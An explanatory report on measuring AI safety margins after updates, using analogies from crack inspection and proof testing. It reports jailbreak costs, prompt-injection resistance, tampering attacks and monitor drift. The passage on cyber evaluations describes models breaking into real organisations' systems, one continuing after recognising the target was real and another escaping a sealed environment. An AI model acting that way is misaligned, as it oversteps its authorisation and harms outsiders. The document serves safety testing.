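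The held-out datasets varied the training content, but every run used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. When Nghiem and colleagues retrained all the weights of the same models, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous states, compared with 1.8% under LoRA. Higher readings still tended to mean more misalignment, but a given reading no longer corresponded to the same amount of it. Drift built up over about 60 training steps under LoRA but levelled off within 10 under full fine-tuning.

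A monitor can make larger errors on a new model. Monitors calibrated on the smaller models worked well on Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but on a Qwen model of the same size, the random forest monitor missed every dangerous state. Recalibrating it on data from that model reduced its miss rate to 16.4%. Longer training was easier to handle than a new model once the calibration data included a long harmless run and the monitor accounted for the number of steps.

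The most worrying failure for a drifting system occurred when fine-tuning began from an already misaligned model. The monitor did not detect the problem, and recalibration did not restore a good balance between misses and false alarms. Each update to a deployed model may start from weights that earlier updates have altered. Small changes between versions can add up, so testers should keep the original release as the reference and recheck the curve against measured failure rates.

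### Probability of detection

Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks judge their instruments by a stricter measure, the probability of detection. AFGROW's guidance on crack growth defines this as the proportion of all cracks of a given size that an inspection system will find when representative inspectors use it in a defined setting. The curve of this probability against crack size usually rises from near zero for tiny cracks to near one for large ones.

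To estimate the whole curve, engineers need specimens with 40 to 60 flaws of different sizes, according to the *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021). They also need unflawed specimens, because an inspector who calls every part defective would find 100% of the cracks. Cracks that are almost certain to be found or missed add very little information about the curve, according to AFGROW.

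Aerospace companies often need to know about only one critical size. ASTM's *Data Points*, a column from the standards organisation, explains the usual demonstration. An inspector examines 29 independent sites, each with a crack of that size, and has to find all of them. If the true probability of detection were only 90%, the chance of doing so would be

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

This is less than 5%, so an inspector who finds all 29 has shown at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. An inspector who misses one may examine 17 more sites and passes by finding the cracks at all of them, because 45 finds out of 46 support the same claim. The second chance weakens the test a little, since an inspector with a true detection rate of exactly 90% would pass about 7% of the time over both rounds. Good inspectors often fail, too. Someone who finds 95% of cracks has only a 23% chance of finding all of the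 first 29.

Leser, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology to Evaluate the Feasibility of Descoping Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*, used the same standard of 90% detection to work out what NASA would lose by inspecting less. SpaceX had suggested that some inspections added little because they rarely found a flaw. The researchers broke the probability that a part fails into three factors:

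P(failure) = P(flaw exists) × P(inspection misses it) × P(missed flaw causes failure)

Without the inspection, the middle factor becomes 1. Dropping an inspection that finds 90% of flaws therefore makes failure ten times as likely, and dropping one that finds 99% makes it a hundred times as likely. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often flaws occur.

To estimate this, the researchers used SpaceX's records for 33,630 drilled bolt holes. Inspectors had found six crack-like flaws, which gives an upper bound of 0.04% per hole. To show a risk below one in a million, NASA would have needed at least 3 million inspections without a flaw. All six flaws were in one of the three types of part, which may mean that pooling the parts had hidden a weaker type. The researchers discarded the first two of the five years of records because the part drawings and reporting forms were still changing.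 Under their method, any change to the manufacturing process that could affect the flaws invalidates the old estimate.

Similar reasoning applies to model updates. In an invented example, a provider has shipped 20 updates, and none took the shop's agent over its limit. With 95% confidence, the next update has at most a 14% chance of doing so. If a probe of the model's internals caught 90% of such harmful updates, the chance that the next update is harmful and the probe misses it would be at most 1.4%. But the 14% holds only if the provider makes the next update in the same way as the others. New training data or a new reward signal may change the odds, just as a new drill would.

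### What a model probe would have to show

For a model probe, the equivalent of a cracked part is an update that raises the failure rate by a stated amount. A demonstration for the shop's agent might go like this:

1. Define the defect, for example a rise to at least 40 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks, twice the limit.
2. Make 29 altered versions with defects near that size, using different training data and methods, and confirm each one by behavioural testing. At 40 per 100,000, testing 50,000 tasks would produce about 20 failures, usually enough to show that the version is over the limit.
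3. Fix the threshold for an alarm, then run the probe. It has to flag all 29.
4. Run it on harmless updates as well. About 60 without a false alarm would show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

The behavioural tests in the second step would take about 1.45 million tasks, far fewer than a full calibration curve would need. But a successful demonstration would only support using the probe as an alarm. An operator would know that the probe catches at least 90% of updates like the 29, but not how much margin remains after an update that does not set it off.

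The reported results for Nghiem and colleagues' monitor come fairly close to this standard. On the new datasets, 24 runs became dangerous, and the monitor flagged all of them. The alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint as the crossing in 16, and after it in four. Flagging 24 out of 24 would show a detection rate of at least 88% if the runs were independent.

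The 24 training runs were not independent, because they came from four models, each trained three times on each of two harmful datasets. If each pairing of a model and a dataset counts as one trial, the monitor detected all eight, which gives a lower bound of 69% on its detection rate. A shop that uses only one of the four models has evidence from two kinds of harmful training, and the lower bound falls to 22%. The monitor has been tested on too few different kinds of harmful update to meet the aerospace standard, though this does not show that it is bad. Many of the updates it was tested on were probably easy to detect, like large cracks.

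### When the instrument drifts too

An update to a model can change both the system and the instrument used to inspect it, because a probe reads activations that the model itself produces. An ultrasonic scanner, by contrast, stays the same when the structural beam it inspects is replaced.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in safety classifiers. These are small programs that take an embedding, a model's numerical summary of a text, and label the text toxic or safe. They used two Qwen models to embed 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained a classifier for each model. They then left the classifiers unchanged and added noise to the embeddings of the test comments to imitate a model update.

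With noise of 0.01, the classifiers lost less than 5% of their accuracy, measured as the chance of ranking a toxic comment above a safe one. With noise above 0.02, accuracy fell from at least 85% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Their average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of their wrong answers had confidence above 80%. An operator who watched only the confidence scores would probably have missed this failure.

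Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, but the shift was larger than that. In their formula for random noise, each of an embedding's 896 numbers shifts by about 0.02, which would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also estimate that the noise was about as strong as the signal, which would normally leave a classifier less accurate but still somewhat better than chance. More importantly, the shifts were artificial. The researchers report that the classifiers also failed when every embedding was pushed in the same direction or all were rotated together, but they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a broken classifier can still assign high confidence to its predictions, but weak evidence that ordinary updates break classifiers.

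Trait directions could fail in the same way. Nghiem and colleagues take them from the original model and keep them fixed, so an update that rearranged the model's internal representation could alter the readings without altering the trait, or hide a change that mattered. Before inspecting metal parts, inspectors routinely check their instrument against reference pieces with flaws of known size, and Koshti and colleagues advise using at least three. After each update, testers could likewise rerun the system prompts that first defined a direction and check that it still separates the two sides. They should also test any safety classifier on freshly labelled examples, because the classifier's own confidence can't replace that test.

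### Updates with a certificate

An operator could also limit in advance how far updates can move the model's weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a permitted range for every weight. If a weight of 0.40 may lie anywhere between 0.35 and 0.47 and training pushes it to 0.52, the method moves it back to 0.47. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

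They certify that average performance on the original task, measured as accuracy in their experiments, stays above a chosen floor for every combination of weights within the ranges. To prove this, they calculate the lowest and highest outputs the permitted weights could produce for each test input, and use the worst case. They then widen the ranges as far as the floor allows.

The range of change that the method certifies differs from weight to weight and must be calculated for each model. In deep networks, the worst-case estimate grows more pessimistic with each layer, so the method may allow almost no change in the early layers.

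The models in the experiments were small, or the updates touched only a small part of them. One network, with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, recognised handwritten digits. In the image classifier ResNet18, the researchers updated only the final layer after the first task. For language, they trained a single layer on top of fixed embeddings from commercial models to detect hate speech or classify sentiment, and did not certify an update to a whole language model.

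Average accuracy is also the wrong property to certify for rare harms, because a classifier could keep its accuracy while making different and more dangerous mistakes. The method could in principle certify a failure rate instead, but its formula for allowing for a limited test sample requires a very large number of tasks when the rate is small. Certifying the shop's limit of 20 per 100,000 with 95% confidence would require about 37 million test tasks, even if the worst-case calculation allowed no failures, whereas the rule of three requires 15,000 tasks without a failure for one fixed version. The certificate would also cover only requests like those in the test data, so it would not protect the shop if its customers began to ask for something new.

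## Stress testing: raising the load until the system fails

Unlike inspection, stress testing puts a system under strain. For an AI system, the testers are often a red team, people who act as attackers, and the load is their effort.

Only a test that reaches failure measures strength directly. If an agent withstands 40 hours of attack, its strength is above 40 hours, but the test doesn't show by how much. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one method that works across a range of harmful requests) below an estimated $14,000. For these two models,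 the test was a proof test. It doesn't show which of them is stronger, and an update could halve the strength of either without changing the result, as long as the new strength was still above $14,000.

Testers also have to define failure before they start. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an attacking model, without a human expert, to pursue 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories. A panel confirmed 702 harmful answers from Fable 5, which had withstood FAR.AI's test, and 1,620 from Claude Opus 4.8. The results are compatible because FAR.AI looked for a method that works reliably on a few very dangerous subjects, while Franco counted single harmful answers across many. The right definition depends on the harm. For example, a fraudster gains far more from a trick that works on a refund agent every time than from one that works once.

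### Kinds of load

Testers can raise at least five kinds of load.

| Load | Unit of strength | How testers raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert effort | Hours or money spent before a break | Skilled people keep attacking |
| Number of attempts | Attempts before a success | Software repeats and varies the attack |
| Length of task | Messages, steps or hours of work | The conversation or job gets longer |
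| Adverse fine-tuning | Training steps or examples | Further training pushes a copy towards the unwanted behaviour |
| Perturbation of the weights | Size of the change relative to the weights | Testers add growing random changes to a copy |

Anyone who can use a system can test it with expert effort, repeated attempts and longer tasks. Fine-tuning usually requires the weights or a provider's fine-tuning service, and random perturbation always requires the weights. Fine-tuning shows how badly someone could make a model behave on purpose, and random perturbation shows how much careless alteration the model tolerates.

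The number of attempts is the easiest load to count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a strict scoring rule, under which a model with a budget of n attempts passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. If attempts were independent, the chance of passing would follow the formula for a run of clean tasks, (1 − p)^n, where p is now the chance that one attempt succeeds. Small differences in p then matter a great deal when n is large. OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. Over 100 independent attempts, an agent with the lower rate would resist every one only 2% of the time, and an agent with the higher rate would do so 81% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts, even the stronger agent's chance would fall to 12%.

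Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed sooner than the formula predicts, and one who repeats a trick the model recognises may never succeed. Testers therefore need to measure strength at large n instead of calculating it from a rate per attempt.

### Expert hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models by having experts attack them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Breaking the older model took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked on it. Breaking the newer one took a new attack and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as much effort.

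A single time from each model is weak evidence. If the expert was equally likely to succeed in every minute of attack and the two models were equally strong, the newer model would last at least 42 times as long as the older one in only about 2% of comparisons. Some improvement is therefore likely, but the 95% lower bound on the ratio of the models' average times is only about 2. AISI also chose this pair to illustrate progress, so a typical pair would probably show less improvement.

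Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, calls time to break "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. His examples show that each figure applies only to a particular model and kind of harm. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different providers, some took 30 minutes and others 5 hours. The strength of a model's safeguards depended mainly on how much effort its developers had put into them, and most of that effort had gone into a few categories. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), so an operator should not assume that a more capable model will be harder to break.

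AISI's most recent figure is about six hours, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the resulting jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the same figure. The earlier 7-hour result came from a biology test, so the difference does not show that safeguards had weakened. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to a version it has since replaced. AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

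### Twenty capped trials

Testers have to repeat the attack to estimate strength with a stated uncertainty. In this invented example, the shop hires people to find a trick that reliably makes its customer-service agent pay refunds against policy. They run twenty trials, and each ends when the tester finds such a trick or after 40 hours.

At release, three of twenty trials end in a break, after a combined 40 hours of work. The other seventeen each run to the 40-hour cap, so the total is 720 hours, or one break per 240 hours. After an update, six trials end in a break, after a combined 60 hours, and fourteen run to the cap. The total is then 620 hours, or one break per 103 hours.

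Averaging only the trials that ended in a break, which gives 13 hours at release and 10 after the update, excludes every trial in which the agent held out. This makes the agent look far weaker than it is and hides most of the apparent change.

If the update made no difference, each of the nine breaks had a 46% chance of occurring in the later trials, which account for 620 of the 1,340 hours. The probability that six or more would occur there (the one-sided p-value) is about 0.19, so the drop in strength is unproven. Ignoring the hours and comparing 3 broken trials out of 20 with 6 out of 20 gives a p-value of 0.23. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 240 hours per break to 103, the shop would need about 3,000 hours of attack on each version, more than four times what it paid for.

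To turn effort into a margin, the shop needs a limit, which it can base on a fraudster's profits. Suppose a trick earns about £2,000 before the shop notices and blocks it, and a skilled attacker's time is worth £40 an hour. Attacks are unprofitable if a break takes more than 50 hours on average, so the shop sets its limit at 2 breaks per 100 hours. The upper bound comes from the same Poisson calculation as for harmful actions, with hours of attack in place of tasks.

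| | Release | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 3 | 6 |
| Hours of attack | 720 | 620 |
| Hours per break | 240 | 103 |
| Upper bound, breaks per 100 hours | 1.08 | 1.91 |
| Safety factor | 1.9 | 1.05 |

The shop has not shown that the agent became weaker, but its evidence is now barely enough to show that attacks are unprofitable. A higher refund cap would make attacks more profitable and could push the safety factor below 1.

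These figures assume that a break is as likely in the fortieth hour as in the first. The estimate of 240 hours is six times as long as any trial, and the testers observed only that 15% of trials ended in a break within 40 hours. Breaks will become rarer over time if testers try familiar tricks first and then run out of ideas, or more common if they gradually learn the agent's habits. The shop can check for either trend by plotting the share of trials still unbroken against the hours worked. It should also compare the tricks used, because if all six breaks after the update came from the same loophole, fixing it might restore most of the margin.

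### A safety case built on effort

For large-scale harms, an attacker's motive is rarely profit, and a limit based on break-even costs doesn't work. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a fuller way to turn effort into risk. They imagine an AI assistant that could help a novice with less than $30,000 cause such a harm. Its safeguards include training to refuse, filters on requests and answers, account bans and fast repair of known jailbreaks. The developer estimates the remaining risk as follows:

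1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone attempting the harm would ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.
3. The developer plots each red-teamer's fulfilled requests against the hours spent. Bans would interrupt the work, so the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the time it would take to get another. A separate team measures that time.
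4. The developer combines the curves and extends them into a trend.
5. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, and how their chance of success grows with time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected one.

The red team's hours enter the model through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests a person has made, Q is the number they would make per day with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. The chance of success is p_pre without safeguards and p_post with them. The safeguards add a delay of E(r) but do not change what a person can eventually achieve.

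The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The developer calculates R for the protected assistant and for a world without it, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

In a simplified example with invented figures, 100 people a year attempt the harm, and those who complete the work have a 10% chance of success. With an unprotected assistant, the work takes 30 days and 20% of people persist that long, so there are 2 successes a year. If safeguards triple the time to 90 days and only 2% of people persist that long, successes fall tenfold, to 0.2 a year. If 10% persist, successes only halve, to 1 a year. The result therefore depends as much on a guess about persistence as on anything the red team measured.

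Clymer and colleagues expect the safeguards to weaken after release, because many more people will be looking for weaknesses and sharing what they find. They want the red team to keep working throughout deployment, with access to any jailbreaks that circulate online or on black markets. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check that this is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because each attempt to cause the harm takes weeks or longer. The simulation assumes the number of attempts stays the same, but a well-publicised jailbreak could attract new people and leave the developer less time.

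Clymer and colleagues describe their risk calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, such as the assumption that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The developer can choose cautious values, but too much caution produces false alarms. The argument is also hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, when the harm follows within days, or when there are too many routes to it for one set of requests to represent. The model is probably most useful for showing which estimates matter most. For example, if the result depends on persistence, the developer knows to study that next.

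### Altering a copy

A developer can also stress a copy of the model by changing its weights or activations, which researchers call tampering. Such tests are relevant to models with public weights because attackers can make the same changes. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) argue that tampering is informative about closed models too. They used both prompt-only attacks and tampering to test leading methods of safety fine-tuning and unlearning (training intended to remove dangerous knowledge).

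The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks. Models that resisted one attack well also tended to resist the others, so a few underlying numbers could describe most of the differences between models. These correlations are useful because testers cannot try jailbreaks that do not exist yet. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the model after each update, count the training steps until its refusals fail, and treat a falling count as a warning. However, the count would not convert into expert hours, and the correlation with prompt attacks holds only for some kinds of tampering.

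OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish, to look for the worst an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them, giving it a web browser and rewarding success. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

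Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. The altered model might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, but it did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached "High". Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology evaluations. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

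OpenAI increased the load as far as it could with its own training methods, which few attackers could match in 2025. But the model did not reach the limit, so the study gives a minimum for the load the model can withstand, as FAR.AI's test did for Fable 5. Someone with better data or methods may later push the model further, and OpenAI cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Comparing the model with o3 also shows which side of the limit it was on, but not how far away it was.

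*TamperBench* (2026) combines attacks, defences and scoring rules in one toolkit to make tampering tests comparable. It covers harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks, so it is also relevant to operators who adapt a model for ordinary business. It scores both how harmful the altered model's answers are and how well the model still performs on general questions. Both scores are necessary because tampering can damage a model so badly that it complies with every request but gives useless answers.

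A safeguard can work well in ordinary use and still have little safety margin. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

### When the testers improve

A system's measured strength can fall even though nobody has changed the system, because testers have become better at breaking it. Davies has seen attackers in AISI's work devise more sophisticated methods each time defences improved. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model that used to withstand hours of expert effort may now withstand much less.

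The loss of margin is real in the sense that criminals will eventually have the new methods too, but it isn't drift in the system, and going back to the previous version would not help. To tell the two causes apart, the shop should have the same testers attack the old and new versions over the same period, without telling them which is which. In the invented example, if twenty fresh trials on the release version now produced five breaks in 640 hours, instead of three in 720, that would suggest that better testers account for much of the apparent fall.

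Testers can also run identical attacks on both versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that on one set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If the attacks were the same, the gap can't be due to better testers, but it might be due to the choice of attacks. The Astra system card describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacking models wrote specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so it was bound to make those models look weak. A developer may also have trained the new model to resist similar attacks. As a precaution, OpenAI used an attacking model that had supplied none of Astra's training data to write half the prompts in each of those evaluations. It also used adaptive attackers, which change their approach in response to the model's answers. Adaptive attacks are closer to what a real attacker would do, but they make the comparison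 between versions less fair than fixed attacks do.

### Other loads and ordinary use

An update can make a system stronger against one load and weaker against another. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than any of the company's earlier frontier models. But in September 2026, AISI found that in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which sabotage software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. Someone who tracked only Astra's resistance to jailbreaks would have concluded that its safety margin had grown.

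Testers should choose which loads to raise based on what has changed around the system. For example, if a shop gives its agent a memory, the important load may be the number of notes the agent has accumulated. If the shop lets the agent handle a complaint from start to finish, the length of the task may matter more than how cunning the customer is.

We also need a model to predict failures in ordinary use from results at high load. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 customers a year each spend two hours trying to trick the agent. At one break per 103 hours, their 80 hours would produce about 0.8 successful tricks a year. But this assumes that customers are as skilled as paid testers and work alone. If one customer posts a successful trick online, others can copy it without any skill.

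The shop could also test the agent at several milder loads, for instance by measuring how often it gives in after one, three and ten insistent messages. It could then extrapolate the failure rate to normal conversations and compare the result with live traffic. Engineers similarly age components quickly at high temperatures, but they can rely on physical laws that relate temperature to ageing. No such law exists for language models, so the shop should trust its extrapolation only where live data support it. Even a good extrapolation would cover only failures under pressure, and the 8 harmful actions in the shop's release test happened during ordinary tasks.

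## When the system can be neither broken nor copied

A developer can copy a model's weights and break the copy as often as it likes, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss towards dangerous abilities. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can do the same. It may therefore seem that no AI system is ever like a single irreplaceable beam.

Most people cannot copy the AI system they use or test. A business that uses a closed model through a provider's interface never holds the weights, and neither do most outside testers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes five kinds of access to an AI system, only one of which lets a tester copy the weights.

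Even a perfect copy of the weights leaves out the system's live state. The invented shop's customer-service agent keeps notes on customers, holds an account with a payment company, reads live order records and deals with people who have learned how it responds. The shop could copy the notes, because they are files, but not the payment company or the customers. The provider has the weights and the shop has the notes, so neither can copy both without the other's help.

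### What a clean record shows

If nobody can load a system until it breaks, most of the remaining evidence is its record in use. The argument against relying on that record has three premises:

1. If a system passes a test at a given load, its strength at the time was at least that load.
2. The margin is the strength minus the load in use.
3. In ordinary use, the system meets only the load in use.

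It follows that a clean record in ordinary use shows that the margin is not below zero, but not how large it is.

The margin in this argument is measured in units of load, such as hours of attack or number of insistent messages. The shop's safety factor of 2.8 compares failure rates, and the shop can calculate it from ordinary tasks. But it holds only for the current mix of requests and doesn't show how much harder customers could push before the failure rate exceeded the limit.

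Suppose two shops run agents A and B. Customers who are unhappy with a refusal repeat their request up to 3 times. Agent A can withstand 4 repeats and agent B can withstand 39, so their margins are 1 and 36. After a year and 400,000 tasks, neither has paid a refund against policy, and their records are identical. Then a popular post advises customers to ask six times. Agent A starts paying such refunds that day, but agent B does not. An update that reduced the number of repeats each agent can withstand by 2 would also have made A fail but not B.

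A longer record would not have helped anyone tell the agents apart. For someone who is unsure whether an agent's strength is 4 or 39, the record changes the odds like this:

odds after = odds before × P(record | strength 4) / P(record | strength 39)

Both probabilities are 1, because an agent of either strength always withstands 3 repeats. The odds therefore stay the same whether one year passes or ten.

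Real agents don't have such sharp breaking points. A weak agent would probably fail now and then at 3 repeats, so a long record contains some evidence about strength. The amount of evidence depends on how steeply the failure rate rises with load, and ordinary use gives no information about the failure rate above the heaviest load customers apply.

The third premise is also too simple, because the load varies. If two customers each repeated a request 12 times and the agent refused them both, the shop has learned something about the agent's strength at 12 repeats. Such cases require no extra testing, so the shop should record the heaviest loads its agent has survived. But two successes show only, with 95% confidence, that the agent would fail at that load less than 78% of the time.

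### Near misses, similar systems and internal signs

A beam that sags before it breaks gives its owner time to prop it up. The shop might get a similar warning from near misses, such as refunds that the agent tried to pay against policy but a second check blocked. Suppose the release test of 200,000 tasks contained 80 near misses as well as the 8 harmful actions. If both rates doubled, the next 100,000 tasks would contain about 8 harmful actions and 80 near misses. The rise in harmful actions would have a p-value of 0.13, above the usual 0.05 threshold, while the rise in near misses would have a p-value below 0.0001.

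This works only while near misses and failures rise together. If the second check became laxer, it would block fewer bad refunds, so near misses would fall as harmful actions rose. Some systems also fail suddenly, without getting gradually worse first. The notes in *The Memory Trap*, for example, took an agent from almost never skipping a necessary check to skipping it most of the time. A shop that sees no near misses may therefore have either a robust agent or one that could fail suddenly.

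Engineers can estimate a beam's strength by breaking others from the same batch, but among AI models, weaknesses carry over more reliably than strengths. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by designing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. If a trick breaks an open model, it is worth trying on the shop's agent. But if the open model resists, the agent may still have a different weakness. The time AISI's experts needed to break recent models also varied tenfold, so an estimate borrowed from another model could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even two agents with the same weights may differ if one has a bad note in its memory.

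Internal signs are attractive because testers can read them without putting the system under load. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Testers can never rule this out by sampling answers alone. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model would be very unlikely to tailor its answers to the user's politics. The absence of any such classifier would be stronger evidence than a sample of answers that showed no flattery, though failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

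Estimating a breaking load from an internal sign is harder. Testers need a calibration curve, which they draw by breaking several similar systems and recording the internal reading of each. The curve may then become unreliable, as it did for Nghiem and colleagues when they changed the fine-tuning method. Internal signs can therefore reduce the number of systems that testers need to break, but not to zero.

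### Proof tests

A proof test gives a better minimum than ordinary use because the tester chooses the load. The load should be high enough to allow for whatever may change before the next test:

proof load = present load + possible rise in load + possible loss of strength

The shop's customers repeat a request up to 3 times. If the shop thinks this could rise by 3, and that an update could reduce the number of repeats the agent can withstand by 4, it should test the agent at 10 repeats. The figure of 4 is a guess unless the shop has measured how much earlier updates reduced that number.

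For an AI system, a proof test is a set of bounded trials above the normal load. The shop's testers could use their own customer accounts, with each refund capped at £1 and a member of staff ready to stop the trial. If the agent refuses in all 59 trials at 10 repeats, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate at that load is below 5%, because 0.95^59 is about 0.048.

A 5% failure rate at 10 repeats can still fit within the limit of 20 per 100,000 because customers rarely push that hard. If 10 in every 100,000 tasks reach 10 repeats, failures at that load add at most 0.5 per 100,000 to the overall rate. If a popular post raises that to 1,000 in every 100,000 tasks, the same trials are consistent with up to 50 failures per 100,000, well over the limit. The shop would need about 150 clean trials to bring this figure down to 20, and more to leave room for other kinds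 of failure.

The trials cover only one kind of pressure, and the result may not hold after the next update. The trials can also change the agent. A tester who tells it to stop asking for confirmation could leave the kind of note that makes it unsafe, so the shop has to restore the notes afterwards. The precautions make the test less realistic, because an agent that refuses to give away £1 may behave differently with £5,000, and it may recognise a run of tiny refunds as a test.

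### When a test reaches real organisations

Bounded trials are safe only if the bounds hold. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where they did not. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could break into computer systems, using capture-the-flag challenges with fictional targets. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

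In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company unconnected with the exercise. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

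The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic began to look for them only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, stopped its cyber evaluations and contacted the three organisations. The two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Evidence of the break-ins had been in the test transcripts for up to three months. This delay is a serious problem for anyone who relies on near misses as a warning, because they are no use until someone reads the records.

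Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000. A pilot of a few thousand runs would probably have found none, unless it included one of the exercises that went wrong.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. That explains much of what happened, but in all four of its runs Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and continued the attack anyway. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepts that this fell short of ideal behaviour, and was discussing an outside review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic also points out that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Still, three models from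 the same developer reacted differently to signs that their targets were real, which is another reason to be cautious about judging one system by related ones.

The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for the public, because the company wanted to measure what the models could do. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Removing safeguards may therefore make a stress test more informative about the model but also more dangerous to outsiders.

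Anthropic's main remedies are to check every route to the internet before a test, watch the logs while it runs, and tell the model which systems it may attack. The shop's equivalent is to make sure a test conversation cannot open a real customer's records or send money to a stranger. Such checks reduce the risk but do not remove it. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, which no checklist would have included.

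### Steel specimens inside a reactor

Operators cannot break a working reactor's pressure vessel to test its strength, and testing a new vessel would not show the effects of years of use. Heat and neutrons gradually change the steel, and the most important property is its fracture toughness, or resistance to cracking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires many reactor operators to keep steel specimens in capsules between the vessel wall and the core. According to the NRC's summary, the rule applies to commercial light-water reactors whose vessels will receive more than 10^17 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre over their design life.

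Operators withdraw the capsules one at a time, over many years, and break the specimens. In a Charpy test, for example, a swinging hammer strikes a small notched bar, and the energy needed to break it indicates how tough the steel is. Monitors in the capsules record the temperature and the neutron dose. Steels more sensitive to neutrons need more capsules.

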